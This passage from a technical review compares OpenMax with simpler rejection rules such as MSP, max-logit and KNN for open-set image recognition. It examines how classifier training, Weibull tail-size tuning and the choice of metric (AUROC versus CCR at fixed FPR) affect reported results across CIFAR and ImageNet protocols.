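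Max-logit's poor result on extreme and synthetic images suggests another reason for OpenMax's large lead. Max-logit works only if unfamiliar images produce low logits. A classifier trained only on almonds against a blue background was never trained to give a landscape low logits, and may give it a higher logit than it gives a real almond. If OpenMax measures distance between logit vectors, as Bendale and Boult did, it can reject images whose logits are too high as well as those whose logits are too low.

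That would be an argument for measuring distance, as the fooling images were in 2016, but not for the Weibull in particular, since KNN does slightly better than OpenMax on both groups. MDS, which uses plain distance from class means, reaches 92.2% on extreme images and 89.7% on synthetic ones, three to four points below OpenMax but more than ten points above both MSP and max-logit.

### Accepting 99% of known inputs

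A food-sorting company may not want to throw away 5% of its good almonds. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report how many unknown images get through when the threshold accepts 99% of known ones. OpenMax does much worse by this measure:

| Method | Unknown images accepted when 95% of known images are | When 99% are |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 32.0% | 71.4% |
| MSP | 62.3% | 81.5% |
| Max-logit | 54.2% | 71.6% |
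| KNN | 29.1% | 49.4% |

At 95%, OpenMax is close to KNN and far ahead of max-logit. At 99%, it is level with max-logit and accepts 22 percentage points more unknown images than KNN. On far OOD at 99%, OpenMax accepts 80.3% of unknown images, compared with 71.1% for max-logit, despite an AUROC of 91%.

Saturation of the Weibull curve is a likely cause. Known test images tend to lie farther out than training images, so a few percent of them can easily get a w close to 1, as a photograph of a forest does. A threshold that accepts 99% of known images must accept some of these outliers, along with many unknown images that have nearly the same score. KNN avoids this problem because its distance keeps growing, so an odd-looking almond still gets a smaller distance than the forest.

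The results on the extreme images fit this account. OpenMax separates these images from known ones well overall, with an AUROC of 95.2%, but accepts 60.6% of them at the 99% setting. KNN has almost the same AUROC and accepts 39.0%. If saturation is the cause, a distance multiplier above 1 should help.

Krumpl and colleagues found that OpenMax's error more than doubled between the 95% and 99% settings on the Kernels and Food-grade tasks, an unusually large increase compared with other methods. A fixed tail size probably doesn't fully explain this. Kernels has about 12,600 training images per class and Food-grade about 900, so the same tail size would put the halfway point of w at very different percentiles. The almond task didn't show the same jump, though it has about 1,300 images per class, not many more than Food-grade.

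## Does a better-trained classifier remove the advantage?

OpenOOD and ICONIC-444 hold the network fixed and compare rejection rules. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) instead kept the rule simple and improved the network. They found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Most open-set papers had reported beating MSP easily, but Vaze and colleagues argue that much of this success came from comparing new methods with a poorly trained classifier.

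### Accuracy and rejection rise together

Vaze and colleagues first used the small network found in most open-set papers, which has nine convolutional layers. They trained it on several standard benchmarks, each split five ways into known and unknown classes. They used ordinary training with MSP as the score, and two versions of ARPL, which learns a point for each class representing everything the class is not. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

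That figure partly reflects differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Classification accuracy and rejection performance would therefore correlate to some extent in the pooled results even if better training did not improve rejection.

Comparisons on a single dataset are more convincing. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of several designs, all trained to recognise ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, on two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet categories. The correlation was 0.88 for "hard" categories, which are close in meaning to the known ones, and 0.63 for "easy" categories, which are more distant. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

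Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had already seen this pattern in *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* They trained ResNets on 500 ImageNet classes, varying the depth from 10 to 152 layers and the width from 16 to 128 filters per layer. AUROC on the other 500 classes rose with accuracy.

Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Standard training would achieve this with unlimited data, so they expect networks with fewer test errors to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only images from known classes, so a calibrated classifier can still be highly confident about other images. Roady and colleagues also point out that larger networks are often more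 accurate but less well calibrated, and their larger networks still rejected unknown classes better.

### How much of the gain came from training

Vaze and colleagues improved the training on Tiny ImageNet in stages. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and label smoothing trains the network to give answers with slightly less than full confidence.

| Training and score | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
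|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Same network, max-logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule, max-logit | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random distortion of training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

Earlier papers reported an MSP baseline of 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to code that trained the network for only 30 epochs. Their simplest version, trained for 100 epochs, scored 11 points higher with the same MSP rule.

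Even here, higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains in AUROC. The last step added less than 2 points of accuracy but almost 5 of AUROC, while the change to 200 epochs added 13 points of accuracy and only 5 of AUROC. Label smoothing acts directly on the logits, so part of its benefit probably has little to do with accuracy.

Across six benchmarks, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 79.0% in the old papers to 92.8% with better training. Switching to max-logit raised the average to 94.6%. Better training therefore accounts for 13.8 of the 15.6 points gained.

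### What the largest logit keeps

The case for max-logit starts with the training loss. For an image of class c with logits v = Wφ, the loss is

L = −v_c + log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ).

If the network already gives the right class the highest logit, making the feature vector φ longer widens the gaps between the logits and lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the features of easy images away from the origin. When the network is likely to be wrong, a short φ is better because a long one would produce a confident mistake and a high loss.

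Vaze and colleagues tracked the average length of the vector φ while training on six CIFAR-10 classes. The averages for known and unknown images started out about equal, but the average for known images grew much more. The network apparently responds to unknown images somewhat as it does to images that are hard to classify. Length alone worked well as a score for rejecting unknown images.

For feature vectors pointing in a given direction, the largest logit is proportional to the vector's length. Vaze and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of softmax when they write that it cancels the length. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but halving logits of 10, 6 and 1 lowers MSP from 0.98 to 0.87. However, MSP can't distinguish a short vector from a long one that lies between two classes. For example, a known image with a close rival class might get logits of 10, 9 and 1, while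 an unknown image gets 4, 0 and −5. MSP is 0.73 for the known image and 0.98 for the unknown one, so it would reject the known image first. Max-logit gives them scores of 10 and 4, so it would reject the unknown image first.

OpenMax can use this information too. When the rejection weight w is 0 for every revised class, the logit for "unknown" is 0, and

P(unknown) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)).

Before the Weibull fit has any effect, thresholding OpenMax's "unknown" probability is equivalent to thresholding the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ), a simple rule closely related to max-logit. Training that lengthens the features of known images should therefore help both max-logit and the version of OpenMax that scores inputs by this probability.

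### The OpenMax figures come from the old network

Vaze and colleagues include OpenMax in a comparison table but did not rerun it on their improved networks. The values are AUROC in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The two "CIFAR+" benchmarks use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
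|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, old training | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax, old training | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| MSP, improved training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Max-logit, improved training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

The table attributes the OpenMax row to Bendale and Boult, but they tested only on ImageNet. The numbers match those in Neal and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*. Neal and colleagues ran OpenMax and MSP on the same network, so neither method had a better classifier. OpenMax's AUROC was only 0.3 points higher on average. Its largest lead was 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC of both methods varied by about 4 points between random choices of known classes.

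OpenMax barely improved on MSP in Neal and colleagues' experiments, even though their tuning favored it. They chose a tail size of 20 by grid search because it gave the best AUROC. Calculating AUROC requires unknown images, and they mention no separate set of unknowns for tuning. They also dropped the taper over ranks because they found it unnecessary with fewer than 1,000 classes.

The weak-baseline argument is a serious criticism of papers that test a new method on a carefully trained network but copy the old MSP figures. Many of these papers also copied the old OpenMax figures, so OpenMax was at the same disadvantage as MSP. The gap between max-logit's 94.6% and OpenMax's 79.3% therefore mostly reflects the difference in training. If better training had helped OpenMax as much as it helped MSP, OpenMax would have averaged about 93.2%, slightly above MSP and below max-logit. The table doesn't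 show whether better training would have helped OpenMax that much.

Vaze and colleagues did retrain two other methods. Neal and colleagues' method, which trains on generated images of unknown classes, had beaten the old MSP by 1.8 points on average. With improved training of its final classifier, it reached 86.6%, 6 points below the improved MSP. The stronger version of ARPL had led the old MSP by 14 points. After retraining, it reached 94.5%, level with max-logit. A lead on a weak network can evidently vanish or reverse on a strong one, but each method has to be tested separately.

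### OpenMax and MSP on the same stronger network

Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax beat MSP on AlexNet. Roady and colleagues ran OpenMax on a better network, a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 78.0% of test images from its 500 known ImageNet classes. They measured the area under the curve of CCR against FPR. This area can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on those images.

| Unknown images | MSP | OpenMax | ODIN |
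|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.787 |
| Outdoor scenes | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| The other 500 ImageNet classes | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.714 |

OpenMax and MSP perform almost equally well. ODIN beats both on the photographs. It is a modified softmax threshold that divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and slightly alters the image to raise the network's confidence. Dividing by the temperature alone produced much of the improvement. At a high temperature, the top probability mainly reflects how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, so it behaves more like max-logit than ordinary MSP does.

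A tie to within 0.001 is suspiciously close, and the tuning may explain it. Roady and colleagues chose each method's settings using images of uniform noise, to avoid favouring any of the test datasets. But noise was so easy for this network that it gave little reason to prefer one tail size over another. If the chosen settings left w near 0 for most photographs, OpenMax would have behaved almost exactly like softmax. Their OpenMax score also resembles MSP, because it is zero if "unknown" is the most probable class and otherwise the highest known-class probability. OpenMax added nothing with these settings, but other settings might have done better.

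In an earlier version of the study, *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) also trained a ResNet-18 on 217 classes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. It reached only 55.1% accuracy. They trained another version of the classifier with extra "background" images, teaching it to be uncertain about anything outside the known classes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

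| Network | Unknown images | MSP | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | noise | 97.6 | 85.5 |
| | Places | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| | held-out ImageNet classes | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| Places, ordinary training | noise | 75.8 | 99.2 |
| | ImageNet | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | held-out Places classes | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| Places, background images | noise | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| | ImageNet | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| | held-out Places classes | 60.0 | 59.7 |

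OpenMax does better in every comparison on the weaker network and worse in every comparison on the stronger one, as the weak-baseline argument would predict. Objects and scenes differ in more than accuracy, so the two Places networks make a better comparison. OpenMax's lead disappears there too with the improved training. The background images came from ImageNet, which makes the middle row of the last group too easy. But the lead also disappears on held-out Places classes, where a 3.6-point advantage becomes a 0.3-point deficit.

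Accuracy on the known scenes stayed close to 55%, though. The training removed OpenMax's advantage by changing how the network responds to unfamiliar images, with little improvement in classification.

These AUROC values deserve some caution because the OpenMax results changed greatly between the two versions of the study. For held-out ImageNet classes, the area under the CCR curve is 0.071 in the 2019 version and 0.687 in the 2020 version. The lower figure is hard to believe because, at any threshold, CCR can fall below the share of known images accepted by at most the classifier's error rate, here about 22%. An AUROC of 0.741 therefore implies an area of at least 0.52, unless OpenMax changed a huge number of correct labels. The cause is more likely how Roady and colleagues turned OpenMax's output into a score, since only the 2020 article describes the simplified rule.

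### Which simple rules hold up

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared a wider range of scores on well-trained networks. They mention OpenMax in their review of earlier work but did not test it. Their results can help in choosing the simple rule that OpenMax must outperform.

Across ten small benchmarks, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 averaged an AUROC of 91.6% with MSP, 92.5% with max-logit and 92.6% with energy. Wang, Vaze and Han recommend max-logit and energy as the most stable choices because both use the length of the feature vector and neither needs tuning.

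At larger scale, the advantage on unknown classes nearly vanishes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, max-logit beat MSP by about 0.1 points on easy unknown classes and by less than that on hard ones. Its clear lead was on images of *known* classes with a changed appearance:

| Test images | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy unknown classes | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | 64.6% | 67.9% |
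| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 80.5% | 86.7% |

The last two rows measure how well a rule flags images of known classes in an unfamiliar style. Flagging them can be a useful warning, but a system meant to reject unknown classes might do better to accept a painting of a dog as a dog. For open-set recognition on ImageNet, these results give little reason to prefer max-logit to MSP.

Max-logit's performance also depends on how the network was trained. When Wang, Vaze and Han used Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, MSP averaged 87.8% on the six out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 86.6% for max-logit and 83.5% for energy. Training on blended images makes the network divide its confidence between classes, which seems to reduce the largest logits for known images.

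They also report a close parallel to the weak-baseline argument with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations before computing a score. ReAct had worked well in earlier papers, but adding it to their well-trained ResNet-18 lowered max-logit's average from 92.5% to 91.8%.

### Misclassified images and the choice of metric

AUROC favours max-logit in one respect, because, as in OpenOOD, it gives MSP no credit for rejecting known images that the network mislabels.

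Vaze and colleagues noticed the effect in their results. After 100 epochs of training on Tiny ImageNet, max-logit had a higher AUROC than MSP (69.6% to 68.9%), but MSP had a larger area under the curve of CCR against FPR (51.4% to 50.7%). Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar small reversal on a measure that combines detection with correct labelling, where MSP scored 0.661 and max-logit 0.658.

The gaps are tiny, but so was OpenMax's lead over MSP on the old network. Vaze and colleagues report only AUROC for OpenMax, and AUROC doesn't account for any labels OpenMax changed.

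### Unknown images that accuracy does not help with

The link between accuracy and rejection is weaker for some kinds of unknown images. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used max-logit to reject three kinds of images. AUROC was 83.3% for house numbers, 77.7% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.5% for random noise, even though noise looks nothing like the training data to a person. A stronger network raised all three scores by about 5 points, but noise remained the hardest to reject.

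Wang, Vaze and Han report that more accurate networks do worse at detection on large datasets. They compare only a few training methods and give no correlation coefficient, so this is weaker evidence than the ImageNet comparison across network designs. Both findings can be true, because a larger ResNet may improve accuracy and rejection together, while a special training method may improve one at the expense of the other.

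OpenMax clearly beat both MSP and max-logit on the food photographs in ICONIC-444, even though the networks were over 90% accurate. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a good classifier removes OpenMax's advantage.

Which rule works best may depend on where unfamiliar images land in feature space. Roady and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted its features for pictures of clothing. These features clustered around the origin and rarely reached the distant regions that MSP accepts and OpenMax rejects. Max-logit should work well on images like these. OpenMax is more useful when unfamiliar images produce large logits in unusual combinations, as the fooling images did in 2016 and as some of the ICONIC-444 images probably do.

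## Comparisons with tuned settings on ImageNet

OpenOOD and ICONIC-444 tested OpenMax with what appear to be fixed settings, and Roady and colleagues tuned it on noise. Two later studies, by Bisgin and colleagues (2024) and van den Bergh and colleagues (2026), searched for the best settings using realistic known unknowns, as Bendale and Boult had recommended. The two studies aren't fully independent, since all four people who wrote the first also worked on the second. Both use the later version of OpenMax, which measures cosine distance on the features, applies the distance multiplier m, and scores an input by its highest known-class probability. But they trained their networks differently and tuned for different goals, and the choice of goal greatly affects the results.

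### Three ImageNet protocols

Both studies use three protocols that Palechor and colleagues built from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They chose the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "beagle" under "hunting dog" and "hunting dog" under "dog".

| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknown classes | Training images per known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
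| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes | 1,002 |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 963 |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same mix | 164 from the same mix | 1,023 |

P1 is hard for a classifier but should be easy for a rejection rule, because dogs resemble each other much more than they resemble tools or food. P3 is the opposite, because its known classes are easy to tell apart but each closely resembles some of the unknown ones. P2 lies in between, and Palechor and colleagues kept it small so that researchers could tune on it and use the same settings on P1 and P3.

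Palechor and colleagues trained on 80% of ImageNet's training images and validated on the other 20%. The unknown classes appear only in the test set, which has 50 images per class.

All the classes come from one list with separate labels, so the known and unknown classes don't overlap as they can in larger ImageNet collections. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes another open-set method, cites a finding that a commonly used set of "unknown" ImageNet classes overlaps with the standard 1,000 by more than 40%. A method tested on that set loses credit when it correctly recognises a known object.

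### The two searches

Bisgin and colleagues tried 96 combinations of six tail sizes from 10 to 1,000, four multipliers from 1.5 to 2.3, and four values of α, the number of revised ranks. Van den Bergh and colleagues added a tail size of 50 and α = 1, bringing the total to 140.

Both repeated the search for networks trained in different ways. Ordinary training uses only the known classes. The other methods also use the known unknowns:

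- **Extra class:** the network gets one more output and learns to assign all known unknowns to it.
- **Flat probabilities:** the network learns to give a known unknown the same probability for every known class. Bisgin and colleagues call their version the entropic open-set loss, and van den Bergh and colleagues use a nearly identical one called outlier exposure.
- **Short features:** Objectosphere, which only the 2026 study tested, also pushes the feature vectors of known unknowns towards zero length.

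The table lists the chosen tail size, multiplier and α, in that order.

| Training | Study | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2024 | 1,000 / 2.0 / 10 | 1,000 / 2.3 / 10 | 750 / 2.3 / 5 |
| Ordinary | 2026 | 750 / 2.3 / 5 | 750 / 2.3 / 5 | 100 / 2.0 / 2 |
| Extra class | 2024 | 1,000 / 1.5 / 5 | 750 / 1.7 / 5 | 1,000 / 2.3 / 2 |
| Extra class | 2026 | 750 / 1.7 / 5 | 750 / 2.3 / 3 | 100 / 2.0 / 5 |
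| Flat probabilities | 2024 | 500 / 2.0 / 10 | 500 / 2.0 / 3 | 250 / 2.0 / 10 |
| Flat probabilities | 2026 | 10 / 1.7 / 3 | 10 / 1.5 / 2 | 10 / 2.3 / 2 |
| Short features | 2026 | 10 / 2.3 / 10 | 10 / 2.3 / 5 | 10 / 2.0 / 10 |

Many of these tails are too large to be tails in the usual sense. A tail of 750 is about three quarters of a class. A tail of 1,000 is essentially the whole class, and in P2 it exceeds the average number of training images per class even before OpenMax discards the misclassified ones. At these sizes, the Weibull curve is just a flexible way to turn distances into numbers between 0 and 1.

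The large tails are less strict than their size suggests, because the multiplier moves the boundary back out. On P1, a tail of 750 with m = 2.3 puts the halfway point of the rejection weight w at 2.3 times the 63rd-percentile training distance. Several of the chosen settings are also at the edge of the search grid. In 2024 the largest tail was best in four of nine searches, so a wider search might have found better settings.

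Bisgin and colleagues saw no clear trend by protocol or training method and concluded that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. The small-image experiments of van den Bergh and colleagues support this. With ordinary training, the best tail sizes for the five random splits of CIFAR+10 were 100, 100, 250, 10 and 100, and the multiplier ranged from 1.5 to 2.3. In the fourth split, increasing the number of unknown classes from 10 to 50 while keeping the same known classes changed the best tail size from 10 to 100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the chosen tails there, which went up to 500, were a small part of each class.

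### Why the searches chose such different tails

The flat-probability networks are the most puzzling case. The two studies used nearly the same training methods, but the chosen tail sizes were 250 to 500 in one and 10 in the other. Most of this difference probably comes from how each study scored the settings.

Van den Bergh and colleagues maximised the area under the curve of CCR against FPR. Only a thousandth of the FPR axis lies below 0.1%, so performance there hardly affects the area. Bisgin and colleagues instead added up the CCR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, which gives the strictest threshold as much weight as the others. They also counted a CCR as zero if no threshold could reach the stated FPR. This happens when many unknown images get a probability that rounds to exactly 1, since a threshold must then accept all of them or none.

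The zeros can decide the search. For the extra-class network on P3, with a tail of 1,000 and m = 2.3, the validation results were:

| α | CCR at 1% FPR | At 10% | At 100% | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4% | 50.8% | 76.6% | 1.508 |
| 3 | unreachable | 51.2% | 77.1% | 1.282 |

α = 3 is slightly better wherever both have a value, but α = 2 won the search by a wide margin.

Something similar happened with the flat-probability network on P3, where a tail of 250 won with a score of 1.92, against 1.83 for a tail of 10. Only the larger tail could reach an FPR of 0.1%. Without the CCR at that rate, its score drops to 1.77 and the tail of 10 wins with 1.83. The tail of 10 also wins on P2 when this CCR is left out. So both studies might have picked a tail of 10 for these networks if they had used the same score.

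### How much a bad setting costs

Bisgin and colleagues published the validation results for every combination, which allows a comparison of good and bad settings. The zeros exaggerate some gaps in the sum of four CCRs, so the table gives the CCR at 10% FPR, which every setting could reach. The middle column uses a tail size of 10 with m = 2.0 and α = 5.

| Protocol and training | Chosen setting | Tail of 10 | Setting with the lowest score |
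|---|---|---|---|
| P2, ordinary | 33.9% | 33.4% | 27.0% |
| P2, extra class | 39.0% | 35.6% | 25.9% |
| P2, flat probabilities | 56.9% | 59.0% | 31.7% |
| P3, ordinary | 44.2% | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| P3, extra class | 50.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| P3, flat probabilities | 62.4% | 66.2% | 38.1% |

A bad setting reduces the score by 7 to 25 points. The lowest score always came from a tail of 1,000 with m = 1.5 and α = 10, the combination that lowers the logits of known images the most. On the ordinary P2 network, the best setting had the same tail and α but used m = 2.3.

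The gain from tuning is much smaller, and here the search mostly kept OpenMax from making results worse. A tail of 10 with a multiplier of 2 puts the halfway point of w at about twice the 99.5th-percentile training distance. Few known images, and apparently few similar unknown ones, lie that far out, so OpenMax behaves almost like softmax. On P2 and P3, the tuned settings beat this nearly inactive version by 3.4 points at best, and on the flat-probability networks they were worse at this FPR.

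On P1, by contrast, a tail of 10 with ordinary training had a validation CCR of 19% at 1% FPR and 42% at 10%, while the tuned setting reached 29% and 50%, so the Weibull step did help. P2's best setting scored 1.574 on P1, close to the 1.582 of P1's own best setting, which supports tuning on the small protocol. Tuned settings carry over less well between training methods. The setting that was best for the ordinary P1 network scored 1.82 on the flat-probability network, where a tail of 10 scored 2.19.

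The grid also confirms that α involves a trade-off. On the ordinary P2 network, with a tail of 1,000 and m = 1.5, the share of known images labelled correctly was 60.0% for α = 2 and 65.7% for α = 10. It was lower for α = 2 because OpenMax relabels more images as the runner-up when it revises fewer ranks. But at 10% FPR, the CCR was only 27.0% for α = 10, against 36.8% for α = 3, presumably because more lower-ranked classes contribute to the "unknown" logit. With a tail of 10, the share labelled correctly was 67.2%, and α made almost no difference to either measure.

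### Test results after ordinary training

These are the results, in percent, on the unknown classes for ResNet-50 networks trained only on known classes. A dash means that no threshold reached that FPR.

| Protocol and measure | MSP 2024 | Max-logit 2024 | OpenMax 2024 | MSP 2026 | Max-logit 2026 | OpenMax 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, AUROC | 88.1 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
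| P1, CCR at 0.1% FPR | 7.7 | 14.2 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| P1, CCR at 1% | 31.9 | 50.3 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| P1, CCR at 10% | 55.0 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| P2, AUROC | 77.3 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| P2, CCR at 1% | 18.9 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| P2, CCR at 10% | 44.0 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 50.5 | 58.9 | 51.5 |
| P3, AUROC | 80.1 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
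| P3, CCR at 1% | – | 21.1 | – | 21.4 | 14.6 | 20.9 |
| P3, CCR at 10% | 54.0 | 51.9 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 64.6 |

OpenMax does best on P1, where the unknown images aren't animals. In 2024, with a threshold that accepted only 0.1% of these images, it correctly accepted nearly twice as many dogs as max-logit and more than three times as many as MSP. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that OpenMax handles distant unknowns well because it models only the distances within each class, which don't depend on what the unknowns look like.

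That row needs some caution, though, because 0.1% of P1's 8,300 unknown test images is only about eight images. A handful of photographs of sofas or balls that also show a dog could shift these figures by several points. The CCR at 1% is more reliable because it is based on 83 images. OpenMax leads max-logit there too, by 5 points, but max-logit is ahead at 10%.

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained the 2026 networks with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and accuracy on known classes rose from 67.8% to 77.4% on P1, from 68.3% to 74.0% on P2 and from 77.7% to 85.7% on P3. OpenMax's lead over max-logit on P1 shrank from 14 points to 3 at 0.1% FPR and from 5 points to 1 at 1% FPR. Its lead over MSP also shrank, but was still about 12 points at both rates. Better training therefore reduced OpenMax's advantage without removing it, at least against MSP and with distant unknowns.

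On P2, max-logit is the best of the three in every row. In 2024, the OpenMax settings tuned on the known-unknown classes evidently didn't transfer to the unknown classes. OpenMax had a higher AUROC than MSP on test images from the known-unknown classes (73.0% against 70.2%), but a lower one on the unknown classes (75.9% against 77.3%). The known unknowns in P2 are other hunting dogs, while the unknown classes are other four-legged animals. In 2026, however, OpenMax beat MSP on P2.

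On P3, OpenMax and MSP are almost tied in both studies. Max-logit has the best AUROC, but its CCR at 10% is lower than theirs, and its CCR at 1% is also lower on the 2026 network. Each ImageNet result comes from a single trained network, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

The dashes are partly due to rounding. In single precision, a softmax probability rounds to 1 once the leading logit is about 17 above all the others, so very different images get the same score. Max-logit scores are not capped in this way. Computing the log-odds of the leading class directly from the logits could avoid most of the ties.

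Bisgin and colleagues also tuned the Extreme Value Machine, which fits Weibulls to distances between classes, across 80 combinations of settings. On P1, its CCR at 0.1% FPR was 4.1%, below MSP's 7.7%. On P2, its AUROC was 82.0%, higher than OpenMax's and MSP's but not max-logit's. The researchers suspect that distances to other known classes are a poor guide to unknown ones. Tuning the Weibull fit evidently does not guarantee a good detector, and the choice of distances matters at least as much.

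### CIFAR and the missing OpenMax result

Vaze and colleagues did not rerun OpenMax on a well-trained network. Van den Bergh and colleagues help to fill this gap with their CIFAR experiments. They used the same small network design as Neal and colleagues, trained it well, and tuned OpenMax separately for each split. The table gives averages over the five splits for ordinary training, in percent.

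| Benchmark and measure | MSP | Max-logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10, AUROC | 93.7 | 96.6 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR+10, CCR at 1% FPR | 63.8 | 72.5 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR+10, CCR at 10% | 84.5 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR+50, AUROC | 91.6 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR+50, CCR at 1% | 54.2 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR+50, CCR at 10% | 79.4 | 84.3 | 81.8 |

Better training greatly improved both OpenMax and MSP on these benchmarks, where OpenMax's AUROC was about 80% in the old figures. The two had been roughly level, but OpenMax now beats MSP by about one point of AUROC. Max-logit beats MSP by about three points and needs no tuning. The standard deviations between splits are 0.4 to 0.8 points, so max-logit's lead is larger than the usual variation.

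### Training with known unknowns

A developer who has known unknowns for tuning OpenMax can also train the network on them. Van den Bergh and colleagues obtained these AUROC values on the unknown classes, in percent:

| Training | Protocol | MSP | Max-logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | P1 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| | P2 | 84.5 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| | P3 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Flat probabilities | P1 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
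| | P2 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| | P3 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Short features | P1 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| | P2 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| | P3 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 |

With the extra class, max-logit ranks first, OpenMax second and MSP third on all three protocols. With the other two training methods, OpenMax and MSP perform almost identically. This is unsurprising, because the chosen tail size there was always 10 and OpenMax did almost nothing.

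Max-logit loses most or all of its advantage with these two methods because of what van den Bergh and colleagues call magnitude collapse. Both methods train the network to give known unknowns short feature vectors. If the known unknowns resemble some of the known classes, the network also shortens the feature vectors of those classes, and ordinary images from them get low max-logit scores.

They demonstrated the effect on handwriting, with digits as the known classes and letters as the known unknowns. The letters "i" and "l" look like a 1. At the operating threshold, the two shortening methods correctly accepted between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the scoring rule. The figure was always above 96% for digits other than 1 and 9. Shorter vectors don't directly affect OpenMax's rejection weight, since cosine distance ignores length.

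The 2024 results are more favorable to OpenMax. On P1 with flat-probability training, its CCR at 0.1% FPR was 36.2%, compared with 21.1% for max-logit and 17.0% for MSP. This was the best result Bisgin and colleagues found at that FPR for any combination they tested. At 10% FPR, the three methods were within a point of each other. In the 2026 study, with nearly the same training, OpenMax reached only 28.2% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 36.7% for max-logit. The two studies used different networks and different tail sizes, 500 in the first and 10 in the second. A search that gave more weight to strict thresholds might have kept more of OpenMax's advantage.

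A threshold chosen using known unknowns can also work poorly on new ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues measured operational open-set accuracy, the share of all test images handled correctly at the threshold that worked best on validation data. For MSP on P2, it was 76.4% after ordinary training but only 65.2% after extra-class training, even though the AUROC had improved. The network has probably learned to give the known unknowns a very low probability for every known class, so a low threshold works well on validation data but accepts new unknowns. On the same network, OpenMax reached 78.8% and max-logit 79.7%. Both also clearly beat MSP on P1 and P3. This is a real benefit of OpenMax over MSP, although the benefit of max-logit is slightly larger.

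On CIFAR, training mattered more than the choice of rule. The extra class raised MSP's AUROC from 93.7% to 97.9% on CIFAR+10 and from 91.6% to 98.4% on CIFAR+50. OpenMax had the lowest average of the three on both networks, at 97.3% and 96.9%.

### The dispute over AUROC

In the 2024 study, max-logit had the highest AUROC on every protocol, with one training method or another. Bisgin and colleagues argue that this result is misleading, though they note that it seems to confirm the case Vaze and colleagues made for max-logit. They "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set recognition and included it only to show that it can lead to wrong conclusions. Their main objection, which Palechor and colleagues had also made, is that AUROC ignores whether known images get the right label.

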